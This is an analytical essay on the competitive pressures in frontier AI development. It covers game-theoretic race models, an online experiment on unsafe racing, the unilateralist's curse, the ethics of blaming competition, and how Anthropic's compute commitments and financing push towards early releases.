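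If both firms hold back, they avoid the risk of disaster. When the risk while racing is constant, restraint by both is worthwhile for them if that risk is above 10% a year. A leading firm has reason to slow down alone only if it is above 25% a year. In Fudenberg and Koh's notation, a firm's own development raises its profits at rate α, its rival's development lowers them at rate β, and safety advances at a fraction g of full speed. The lower threshold is (1 - g)(α - β) and the upper one is (1 - g)α.

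Below the lower threshold, the game is a deadlock because both firms earn more by racing. A risk of 9% a year would alarm almost anyone outside the industry, but the harm to outsiders is an externality, which trust between the firms would not reduce.

Between the two thresholds, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case where one firm is slightly ahead. If its rival will join it at the safe speed after catching up, the leader is better off slowing down. If the rival will race regardless, the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down until the rival catches up, and 0.3448 by racing at once. The difference is only 1.5%, but a self-interested leader would still race.

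Above the upper threshold, racing forever is no longer a stable outcome. The leader can gain by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does, because the danger depends on the most advanced system, which for the moment is the leader's.

Both thresholds fall when safety slows firms down less. If safety research raises the safe speed to 80% of full speed, restraint by both firms is worthwhile above a risk of 4% a year, and restraint by the leader alone is worthwhile above 10%. But the thresholds don't always fall to zero. When the danger grows gradually as firms exceed safe limits, racing can remain an equilibrium even if the safe speed is almost full speed.

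The pressure to race also depends on how far the firms have already gone. In this model, existing systems remain dangerous during a pause until safety research catches up. If that would take too long, both firms prefer to keep racing. An agreement that would have worked early in a race may therefore fail later, even though the firms and their incentives are otherwise the same.

Stafford and colleagues give a reason to be careful about the claim that better safety research reduces the pressure. In their model, making a dangerous technology safer can tempt states to use it when they would otherwise have held back. They calculate an example with low enmity, in which one state is ahead and the other behind:

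- If using the most powerful version carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster at each attempt, both states wait.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still waits, but the leader uses a weaker version.
- Below about 17%, both states use the most powerful version they can build.

An improvement that lowers the danger from just above 20% to just below 17% therefore makes an eventual disaster more likely. Improvements beyond that point reduce the overall risk, because the states are already taking all the risks they can. When enmity is high, states may take those risks even without the first improvement, so safety research is more likely to help.

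The two models are compatible because they describe different kinds of progress. Faster safety research lets Fudenberg and Koh's firms develop more quickly without any danger, so they give up less by being careful. In the example from Stafford and colleagues, safety progress makes the reckless choice less deadly but leaves the careful choice unchanged. A safety technique that does some of each could strengthen or weaken the pressure.

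There is less agreement on whether a very high risk stops a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to AGI as a contest to move first, in which a catastrophe would harm every player. Each player expects the same harm from catastrophe whether it races or waits, so fear of being second decides the choice, however great the danger. Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite result because the leader in their model makes a disaster less likely by slowing down. A developer has no such reason to hold back if a rival would cause the same disaster anyway.

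### What rivals know about each other

Firms can keep to a safe speed in the middle range of risk only if they would notice a rival speeding up. But AI companies often have more capable models internally than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed delay between building a model and releasing it, during which the model earns nothing, creates no risk and is invisible to the rival.

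A firm that breaks an understanding to go slowly can develop at full speed during the delay before its rival finds out. The rival can then race too, but both will be moving at the same speed, so the first firm keeps its lead. With the illustrative numbers above and future profits discounted at 30% a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives the following limits.

| Yearly risk of disaster while racing | Longest delay at which restraint can last |
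|---|---|
| **8%** | Restraint cannot last at any delay |
| **12%** | About 8 months |
| **15%** | About 22 months |
| **20%** | About 4.6 years |
| **25% or more** | Any delay |

Rivals need to learn of each other's progress sooner when the race is less dangerous. The assumption that an unreleased model creates no risk probably understates the harm of secrecy, because a system can also cause damage inside the company that built it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to internal work could shorten the delay before rivals learn of each other's progress.

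An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), studies a decision to stop for good. In its model, the danger comes from advancing the technology, not from having it, so it ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the risk of continuing outweighs the profit from pulling ahead of a rival that has stopped. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and have no reason to continue. The same reasoning works with more than two firms, because each stop leaves one fewer in the race, and the last one prefers to stop too. With perfect information, then, having more rivals need not prevent firms from stopping.

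When a firm stops first and its rival is slow to find out, the firm loses ground and remains in danger until the rival notices. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops, and disaster is certain to happen eventually. There are still other equilibria in which both firms stop, so the delay makes a ruinous race possible but not inevitable.

Each firm may also suspect that its rival would keep racing no matter what it saw. Fudenberg and Koh find that if this suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may either stop together or race forever. With high trust, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever.

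Faster news that a rival has stopped doesn't always ease the pressure to race. It encourages a firm to stop first, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it also reduces the downside of continuing until the firm sees its rival stop. If both firms wait, neither stops.

In one of the paper's examples, continued racing would bring disaster in about a year on average, and each firm sees only an 8% chance that its rival is rational. Even that small chance can make stopping worthwhile when racing is so dangerous. The outcome depends on how long firms take, on average, to learn that a rival has stopped. If it takes more than about 2.3 years, they may still stop together on an agreed date. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, waiting for confirmation becomes too tempting and they race to disaster. If it takes less than about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

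These results seem to contradict Armstrong's Oxford model, in which the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. Teams in that model choose their precautions once, so they can use information about a rival only to decide how much risk to take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other and can respond, which gives each a reason not to provoke the other. Information about capability is therefore more likely to reduce the pressure if developers can still change course after receiving it.

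### People in an experimental race

All of these models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment on how people behave. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for research studies, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each participant played a company competing with one other company to develop a technology.

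In every round, both players chose between Safe, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more points. They could see each other's previous choice, progress and accumulated risk. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, and if they tied, they shared the points.

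A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. At a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The results supported neither of the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. They expected people to play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it did not. They added the 10% condition later because their theoretical model predicted a clearer contrast there. From the second round on, people chose Unsafe somewhat less often at 60% and 90%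 than at 10%, but these differences were not significant either.

One reason may be that occasional unsafe play carried little risk in every condition. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, a player could beat an opponent who always played Safe by choosing Unsafe once. Even when the maximum chance of a setback was 90%, choosing Unsafe once carried only a 10% chance.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. Patterns found this way are more likely to be due to chance than predictions that are confirmed. The most consistent one was that people were more likely to play Unsafe after their opponent had done so. The coefficient was 0.61 or 0.64, depending on whether the analysis took the player's first choice into account, so the odds of playing Unsafe were almost twice as high. Someone who would otherwise have played Unsafe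 half the time would play it about 65% of the time. These figures apply to a player who was level with the opponent and had just played Safe.

The evidence about race position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result was barely significant when the analysis included the player's first choice (p = 0.048) and not significant without it (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe while their opponent chose Safe, the coefficients add up to a slight tendency to play Unsafe more when ahead. Winners also played Unsafe more often than losers overall, which is expected when unsafe moves are faster.

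A player's position in the race is hard to separate from their previous choices, because players get ahead by playing Unsafe. Someone who keeps playing Unsafe may be responding to the rival or may have preferred it from the start. People who played Unsafe in the first round tended to do so later. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore treat their results as associations and do not claim that one round's move caused the next.

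They also built a model in which players copy successful strategies. In their reference version, the best strategy at a maximum risk of 10% was always to play Unsafe. At 60% it was to start with Unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90% it was to start with Safe and then copy. But the model matched the actual choices best when they assumed much more random behaviour, and no strategy was as dominant under that assumption.

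Participants could lose only their own earnings from a short online game, and their unsafe choices could not cause a disaster for anyone else. A company's managers face much larger stakes, and they answer to investors and colleagues. They may also impose risks on the public, which could make them more careful than the participants, or less careful if they don't bear the losses. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much more safely people would have played without one.

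Older experiments on tournaments come closer to measuring what competition adds, though few involve a repeated race in which risk builds up. According to Fernández Domingos and Han's review, participants often took greater risks when doing so could improve their rank, when they had little chance of winning, or when more of the reward went to the winner. But the results varied with the rules of the contest, participants' gender and current standing, and whether they had won or lost before.

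## Why good intentions and skill do not remove the pressure

The head of an AI company can end up racing competitors even if she cares more about preventing a catastrophe than about winning, and understands the danger better than any regulator. In some circumstances, her concern for the world pushes her to race.

### Fear of a worse winner

In the two-developer example, a developer whose rival won lost nothing but the prize. Many developers expect to lose more than that, because they believe the rival would abuse the technology or build it carelessly. Let E be the extra cost to each developer if the other one wins, including any harm to the world that the developer cares about. Going fast raises a developer's chance of winning by 40 percentage points whatever the rival does. It therefore gains 40 from the prize, as before, and also avoids 40% of E. The added danger still costs it 10% of L,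 the loss from a disaster. Speed is the better choice if

0.1 × L < 40 + 0.4 × E,

which is the same as L < 400 + 4E.

Suppose L is 500. Two developers that think only of the prize will both be careful, because 500 is above the old threshold of 400. If each believes it would lose 100 if the other won, the threshold rises to 800 and both go fast. The chance of disaster rises from zero to 20%. Each developer's expected payoff is now -100, compared with 0 if both had stayed careful.

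Someone who cares about the world will usually put a higher figure on the disaster too, so concern can raise L as well as E. But in this example, going fast raises the chance of winning by 40 percentage points and the chance of disaster by 10, so a developer that considers a rival's victory more than a quarter as bad as a disaster will go fast however bad the disaster would be. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) give a military example in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, in which leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI weapons if they build them and a 99% chance of losing a war if they don't. If the weapons would remove the risk of defeat, building them makes sense to anyone who thinks defeat would be more than about a tenth as bad as the catastrophe.

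Developers often put the argument in terms of safety. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, Anthropic argues that the world could become less safe if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on without strong ones. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. Amodei (2026) makes a political version of the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that not building AI may leave it to authoritarian powers.

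*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula for the safety version. A developer that believes its own AI is more likely to be safe than its rival's has an extra reason to go first, worth the loss from a disaster multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities. If the loss is 1,000 and the developer puts its own chance of building safe AI at 90% and its rival's at 80%, the extra reason is worth 100, as much as the whole prize in the earlier examples. The size of the disaster makes no difference in the paper's basic model, but here a larger disaster makes racing more attractive, so the most worried developers hurry the most. The paper calls this the "Saviour's Trap" and names Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as people who have reasoned this way. Amodei has since denied that his strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others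 build unsafe AI.

Rivals can reason the same way. Two developers may each sincerely believe that they are the safer one, but at most one can be right. If they disagree about values instead, each may be right by its own standards, and they still race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its opponent will race no matter what. They think no country is in that situation, because racing makes an opponent more likely to race. In the example with L at 500 and E at 100, suppose the rival always matches a fast developer. Going fast then leads to -100. Being careful leads to 0 if the rival is careful too and to -130 if it isn't. Being careful is therefore better if the rival is at least 23% likely to respond with care, even though going fast would be better against any fixed choice by the rival. The worse-rival argument therefore depends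 on how much a developer influences its rivals, as well as on how bad they are.

It also depends on guesses about people the developer cannot observe. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the case of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could set off an explosive chain reaction. At first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which led to Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the likelihood that the United States would use the weapon offensively.

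An AI company has an additional reason to make such errors, since the fear that a worse competitor will win the race is an argument for doing what its investors want anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has used the race with China to argue against rules on copyrighted material, which have little to do with preventing a catastrophe.

### Selection among firms and executives

An industry can become less careful even if no one in it changes their mind. Customers, staff or investors may leave careful firms, and boards may replace careful executives. Hendrycks and colleagues expect something like this in AI, because companies that follow rigorous safety procedures will be slower and risk losing out to less scrupulous ones.

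For selection to work like this, caution must put a firm at a disadvantage that its customers or backers notice, and they must value caution too little to outweigh that disadvantage. The firms or people who take over must also be less careful than those who left. Suppose half the firms in an industry are careful, and each year newcomers replace the 20% of careful firms and 10% of careless firms that fail. If half the newcomers are always careful, the careful share falls to a third and stays there. If the newcomers instead resemble the firms already in the market, for instance because investors back whatever has survived, the careful share keeps falling towards zero.

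The second case doesn't fit frontier AI well, at least for now, because there are few firms, they seldom fail, and a single lucky discovery may matter more to a firm's survival than its safety budget. Selection can act faster on executives than on firms, since a board can dismiss someone in a day. But a founder who controls the votes is hard to remove, and a board that shares her caution won't want to remove her.

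Customers may also favour careful firms. A bank that would lose money from an AI system's mistakes has reason to pay for a reliable one, but much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop a stranger from using the same system to make a weapon. Selection is therefore most likely to weaken the protections that benefit outsiders. Staff are an exception, because some of them care about outsiders. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices, and that rivals became more interested in those practices when they learned this. He has an interest in saying so, but the mechanism is plausible wherever skilled people are scarce.

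Even when no competitor drives them out, careful people who think a technology is too dangerous to build tend to stay out of the field or leave it, as Rotblat did. The people who remain are less worried on average.

### The unilateralist's curse

Optimists have even more influence when any one developer can make a decision that affects everybody. For example, several laboratories may each be able to publish a model for anyone to download, which nobody can then recall. If most of them think publishing it is too dangerous but one disagrees, that laboratory will publish it anyway.

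Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. In their model, N agents all want what is best for the world, and each will act if it believes the effect would be good. Each agent's estimate of that effect is the true value plus a random error. The errors are independent and as likely to be too low as too high. If each agent has a probability p of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the probability that at least one of them acts is

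1 - (1 - p)^N.

Suppose a release is harmful, and its true value is below zero by the size of a typical error in the developers' estimates (one standard deviation). Each developer then has a 16% chance of thinking the release beneficial. With five developers judging independently, the chance that at least one releases is 58%.

Nobody in this model gains from being first, so the curse arises even without competition. Competition makes it worse if it leads developers to release models they judge slightly harmful. The table compares unbiased developers with more skilled ones, whose errors are half as large, and with developers under pressure, who accept an estimated harm of up to half a standard deviation. The actual harm of the release is the same in every column.

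| Number of developers | Unbiased | Unbiased, with errors half as large | Under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 16% | 2% | 31% |
| **2** | 29% | 5% | 52% |
| **5** | 58% | 11% | 84% |
| **10** | 82% | 21% | 98% |

Greater skill helps a great deal, but the mistake is still nearly five times as likely with five skilled developers as with one. These figures assume that the developers err independently. Real laboratories read the same research and run similar tests, so they will often be wrong together. If their errors were identical, the chance of a harmful release would be 16% however many developers there were.

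The same arithmetic applies when any one party can block something useful. If an agreement to slow down needs all five developers to agree, and its true benefit is one standard deviation above zero, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them refuses in good faith.

A developer that knows about the curse can correct for it. Its decision to release matters only if everyone else holds back, and in that case the others have probably seen something that worries them. It should therefore release only if its estimate of the value is above zero by some margin. Bostrom and colleagues calculate this margin for a case in which the true values of possible actions vary about as widely as the errors in estimating them. Each of two agents should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54 standard deviations, and each of four only if its estimate exceeds one.

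The essay *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* describes researchers who must each decide whether to publish a risky paper that is as likely to be good for the world as bad. If there are 15 researchers who each judge correctly 75% of the time, and each follows their own judgement, a harmful paper is almost certain to come out. Rational researchers also consider what the others' silence would suggest about the paper, so they publish only about 15% of the time when their own impression is favourable. By the essay's formulas, a harmful paper then comes out 43% of the time, and a good one stays unpublished 18% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong about 2% of the time.

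Rivalry undermines this correction. The researchers share a goal, so none of them minds if another publishes, but a developer that holds back out of respect for its competitors' judgement may lose customers to one that releases a similar model.

### Safety gains spent on speed

Skilled engineers can make a risky technology less dangerous, but this may tempt developers to use it, as it tempts the states in Stafford and colleagues' model. In the two-developer example with L at 500 and no fear of a worse winner, both developers are careful. If a new technique halves the danger each fast developer adds, from 10 percentage points to 5, going fast adds 25 to a developer's expected losses and 40 to its expected winnings, so both go fast. The chance of disaster rises from zero to 10%, and each developer's expected payoff falls from 50 to 0.

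More progress of the same kind would lower the risk again, but not back to zero unless it removed the danger altogether. If L had been 200, both developers would have been fast from the start, and the same technique would have cut the risk from 20% to 10%.

Developers that can choose any release date may use only part of a safety gain to release sooner. In the winner-take-all case of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a developer deploys AGI as soon as its value, multiplied by the chance that it is safe, covers the cost of deployment. That chance is 1 - e^(-λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is how fast that research progresses.

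Suppose deployment costs 100 and AGI would be worth 100 today, with its value growing by 20% a year. If λ is 0.2, developers deploy after about 3.6 years, with a 48% chance of disaster. If safety research progresses twice as fast, they deploy after 2.5 years, with a 37% chance. If they had kept to the original date, the chance would have been 23%. Faster safety research still reduces the risk, but the developers give up more than half of the possible reduction to deploy earlier.

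In general, total risk falls if developers increase their risk-taking by a smaller factor than a technique reduces the danger. A technique that halves the danger of each step is worth having unless developers respond by taking more than twice as many steps. Techniques that speed up careful work are more promising, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

### How much intentions can change

In all these arguments, a developer's response to pressure depends on what it values, so its values can also make it resist. In the original example, a disaster costs each developer 200 and both go fast. If a disaster would also cost the public 1,000, a developer that counts more than 20% of that loss as its own has more than 400 to lose, and it stays careful whatever its rival does. If the rival still goes fast, replacing one of the two decision-makers in this way halves the chance of disaster, from 20% to 10%.

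A developer is less likely to be careful if it fears that a worse rival will win. If the public would also lose 100 from the rival's victory, the developer has to count more than a third of the public's losses before it will be careful. If the public would lose 250 or more, no amount of concern for the public will make the developer careful. A well-meaning developer that exaggerates how bad its rivals are may therefore behave no better than a selfish one.

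Hendrycks and colleagues recount two occasions in the Cold War when one person's judgement seems to have prevented a nuclear attack. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, American ships dropped depth charges near a Soviet submarine that had lost radio contact. Its captain and political officer agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's commander, happened to be on board and persuaded the captain to wait for orders. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, an officer at a Soviet early-warning centre, judged that a report of incoming American missiles was a false alarm and did not pass it on, although protocol required him to treat it as real.

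Neither man did what his situation gave him strong reasons to do. These cases show that the person in charge can matter, but they are hardly reassuring. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the outcome to luck, because another officer in the same position would probably have acted differently.

### Whether pressure is an excuse

People who say that competition left them no choice may mean that racing was right in the circumstances, or that it was wrong but they should not be blamed. The argument that a worse rival would otherwise win is a claim of the first kind. Whether it holds depends on the facts about the rival, not on how much pressure the person was under. Anyone who makes this argument should be able to say what evidence would change their mind.

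An excuse for a careless choice depends on how much the person would have lost by being careful. A junior engineer who would lose her job and her visa has a better excuse than the executive who set her deadline. In English criminal law, duress is a defence only for people who faced a threat of death or serious injury, and it is never a defence to murder. Losing market share is a much less serious harm. People who joined a criminal gang when they should have foreseen that it might threaten them generally cannot use the defence either. Racing to build AI is not a crime, but the leaders of AI companies entered the race voluntarily, and many of them predicted the pressure they now describe.

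According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no AI company can slow development on its own without regulators. A company can still slow its own work if it accepts some losses, and Amodei says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead. But it may be unable to slow other companies, which would make its restraint less useful.

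The claim that somebody else would have done the same may be true for only some of the harm. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a laboratory deciding whether to let anyone download a dangerous AI model. Withholding it delays only those who have no other way to get something similar. On the paper's baseline assumptions, which are not measurements, a well-resourced adversary such as a hostile state has a 61% chance of finding a substitute within a year. The people who defend computer systems have a 50% chance, so withholding could delay them more than the adversary. But casual wrongdoers may have almost no other way to get such a model, so their access could depend almost entirely on the release. A laboratory that says the model would have spread regardless could be right about the hostile state and still bear responsibility for what the casual wrongdoers do.

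Holding decision-makers responsible also has practical value, because they weigh the prospect of blame or damages when they make choices. In the 1970s Ford sold the Pinto, which it had developed in a hurry to compete with imports and whose fuel tank could explode in a rear collision. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a jury found the company liable despite the competition it faced. The verdict came after people had died, but it gave other manufacturers a reason to be more careful.

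Developers are also responsible for more than the decision to race. A developer that cannot safely hold back alone can still be honest about the risks it is taking and support a rule that would bind its rivals too. If it opposes such a rule while blaming competition for its choices, that excuse is much weaker, because the developer is helping to maintain the pressure.

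## How financing and revenue push towards early release

Contracts can make a delay expensive for an AI developer even when no rival is about to overtake it. Training and running models takes data centres full of specialised chips, and suppliers want firm orders years before they can deliver. The developer therefore commits to payments that it expects to cover with income from models it has not yet built. If it then holds a model back for more testing, it must still make the payments on schedule while it waits longer for the income.

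### The payments Anthropic has promised

Before selling shares to the American public, a company must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission describing its finances and the risks to investors. Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026 and added third-quarter results on 2 November in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion for the quarter, an operating loss of $567 million, and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing.

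Another amendment eight days later put the commitments at $900.9 billion. The schedule below is based on the figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| **October 2026 to September 2027** | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| **October 2027 to December 2030** | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
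| **2031 to 2045** | about $449 billion | $30 billion |

Anthropic's spending commitments are heaviest between late 2027 and 2030. At its third-quarter rate, the company would take in $68 billion a year. Revenue would have to grow by nearly three-quarters to cover the average annual commitment in those years, even before the company pays any salaries. That is less daunting given that its quarterly revenue had grown twelvefold in a year, but the company has still committed money that it will have only if revenue keeps growing.

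According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), $213.8 billion of the commitments falls under agreements that Anthropic or a supplier may be able to end, or that depend on conditions such as the supplier finding financing. Those agreements make up only $4.3 billion of the first year's payments, so they provide very little flexibility soon. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements without a fixed price.

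Anthropic's largest contracts commit it to paying at least $121.3 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon, whether or not it uses the capacity. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026), a Reuters report on an earlier draft of the prospectus, quotes the term that applies if Anthropic uses less than it promised: "we must pay Google the difference".

Revenue has no such minimum. Much of it depends on how heavily customers use the models, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) explains, and customers can cut their usage fairly quickly. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the company believes its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models. The third quarter may have been a mild example of what happens when its models fall behind. Revenue grew by 47% over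 the previous quarter, after growing by 144% the quarter before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with those of OpenAI and others, though he mentions that people may also use AI less in the summer.

Anthropic warned investors that its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, which could lead to accidents and damage the business. It also warned that safety measures may slow the company relative to competitors and reduce its revenue growth. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) describes one delay that the company accepted. Lists of risk factors are weak evidence of how executives behave, since lawyers include almost anything that might later lead to a lawsuit, but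 these warnings do show that the company sees a tradeoff between safety and performance in its own business.

### What a three-month delay does to cash

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer starts the year with $6 billion in cash and plans to release a new model at the start of the second quarter. Its contracts and payroll cost $22 billion in the first quarter and rise by $2 billion each quarter after that. If safety tests delay the release by three months, revenue follows the same path one quarter later, except that a few customers leave while they wait.

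| Quarter | Payments | Revenue if on time | Revenue if late | Cash left if on time | Cash left if late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 22 | 20 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| **Second** | 24 | 26 | 19 | 6 | -1 |
| **Third** | 26 | 30 | 26 | 10 | -1 |
| **Fourth** | 28 | 34 | 30 | 16 | 1 |

If the release is on time, the developer never has less than $4 billion and ends the year with $16 billion. If the release is delayed, the developer runs out of money in the second quarter and has to borrow. The tests cost nothing in this example, so the whole $15 billion difference is lost revenue. The developer would lose $14 billion of it even if every customer waited.

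This loss becomes a shortage because the developer's payments are fixed. If suppliers let it delay each payment increase by three months as well, its cash would never fall below $1 billion. A large reserve would also help, because a developer that started with $30 billion would lose the same $15 billion but could finish its tests without raising more money.

Anthropic could still pay its bills if it delayed a release by three months. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice what falls due over the following year. In November it sold shares in an $81.3 billion offering that CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls a record, although the prospectus also allowed existing shareholders to sell some of their own shares. The operating loss is not a sign of distress either, because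 it includes $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. For now the pressure comes from larger payments after 2027 and from the growth the company needs before then.

OpenAI had less room for delay in 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a financial newsletter by capefearadvisors, cites accounts that the writer Ed Zitron made public and the *Financial Times* verified. They show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, so OpenAI spent about $2.60 for every dollar it earned. Nearly half of the costs were payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power and a major shareholder. A company with losses this large depends on continued investment, so a delay just before a fundraising round can hurt it long before its cash runs out.

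OpenAI's commitments are harder to determine than Anthropic's. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, but his public remark gave less detail than a securities filing would. Some of the largest figures also include other companies' money. OpenAI shares the cost of Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centres, with the investment companies SoftBank and MGX and the software company Oracle.

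### Buying too much or too little capacity

A developer could avoid some of this pressure by ordering less computing capacity, but that is difficult. Amodei explained at a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue it will produce. If Anthropic buys too little, it may lose customers to competitors, and if it buys too much, it may not earn enough to pay for it.

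Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who must order copies before knowing how many people will want one. Let u be the profit the buyer misses for each unit it is short, and o its loss on each unit that stands idle. Another unit is worth buying as long as the chance of using it, multiplied by u, exceeds the chance of its standing idle, multiplied by o. The buyer should therefore stop when the chance that it has enough capacity reaches

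u/(u + o).

Suppose a unit of capacity costs 1 and earns 2 if customers use it. Then the loss from each unit of shortage (u) and the loss from each idle unit (o) are both 1, and the developer buys until it has a 50% chance of having enough. If each unit of shortage also sends customers to a rival for good, at a cost of 2 in later profits, u rises to 3 and the target rises to 75%. The developer will then pay for capacity it cannot fully use three times out of four, even though its decision was right given its own costs and revenues. If the company would go bankrupt in a slump and leave its creditors with half the loss on idle capacity, o would fall to 0.5 and the target would rise to 86%.

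Even a careful executive can therefore choose to over-commit, though it is expensive, and every idle data centre is then a reason to release something that will use it. The main cause in the example is the fear of falling behind, which can have this effect even if it is mistaken.

Anthropic's experience gives it a reason to buy more computing power. The company acknowledges that it underestimated its needs. It then had to buy capacity on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than long-term ones, and it names this as the main reason for its third-quarter loss. Its executives will probably remember that shortage better than the risk of buying too much.

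Short-term contracts let a developer stop paying if it decides to delay a release, an advantage that doesn't appear in its accounts. Anthropic's agreements with Elon Musk's company xAI could lead to $84.5 billion in spending through 2029, but Anthropic can cancel most of it at 90 days' notice. Part of the higher price of such contracts pays for this freedom to delay. A developer that took its safety thresholds seriously could reasonably pay that premium for part of its capacity.

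It is unclear whether Anthropic has bought too much computing power. Amodei says the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it could still meet its obligations if demand were weak. By his own estimate, then, there is roughly a one-in-ten chance that demand will be even lower. The company also expects demand for advanced AI to exceed the supply of computing power, in which case it could rent out whatever it did not need. But renting it out would help least in a general slump, when other developers would also have idle capacity.

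### Who applies the pressure

Investors have the most obvious interest in growth, but those who buy Anthropic's shares on the stock exchange cannot dismiss its management. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company controlled by the seven co-founders holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. Other investors can sell their shares or decline to buy more. According to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026), investors expected a valuation of $2 trillion in August, but only $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion by October. Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports a final valuation of $1.5 trillion.

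The share price matters to a company that needs more capital. To raise $80 billion, it has to give new investors about 5% of the company at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, but 8% at $1 trillion. Executives notice this difference without anyone threatening them, and a delay that disappoints the market is worse for them shortly before a share sale than a year earlier.

Suppliers and lenders have contracts, which put more pressure on a company than opinions do. If Anthropic failed to meet certain obligations, such as a payment, it could be in default on others, have to repay debt sooner and risk losing the computing power it would need to recover. Some suppliers have borrowed, or will need to borrow, to buy chips and build data centres, so banks that have never dealt with Anthropic also have a stake in its growth.

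Google, Amazon and Microsoft are Anthropic's investors, customers, suppliers, distributors and competitors. Anthropic told investors that these companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. A supplier with a rival model has some reason to welcome Anthropic's delays, even if it also has some reason to regret them as a shareholder, and it can make those delays more costly in either role.

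Customers can put pressure on an AI company by leaving or by using competitors' offers to negotiate lower prices. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, notes that a small number of customers and distribution channels bring in a large portion of Anthropic's revenue, so losing even one large customer could hurt the company. Lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. A customer who switches to a competitor's newer model may not want any company to skip tests, but managers at the company they left see only that they lost a customer.

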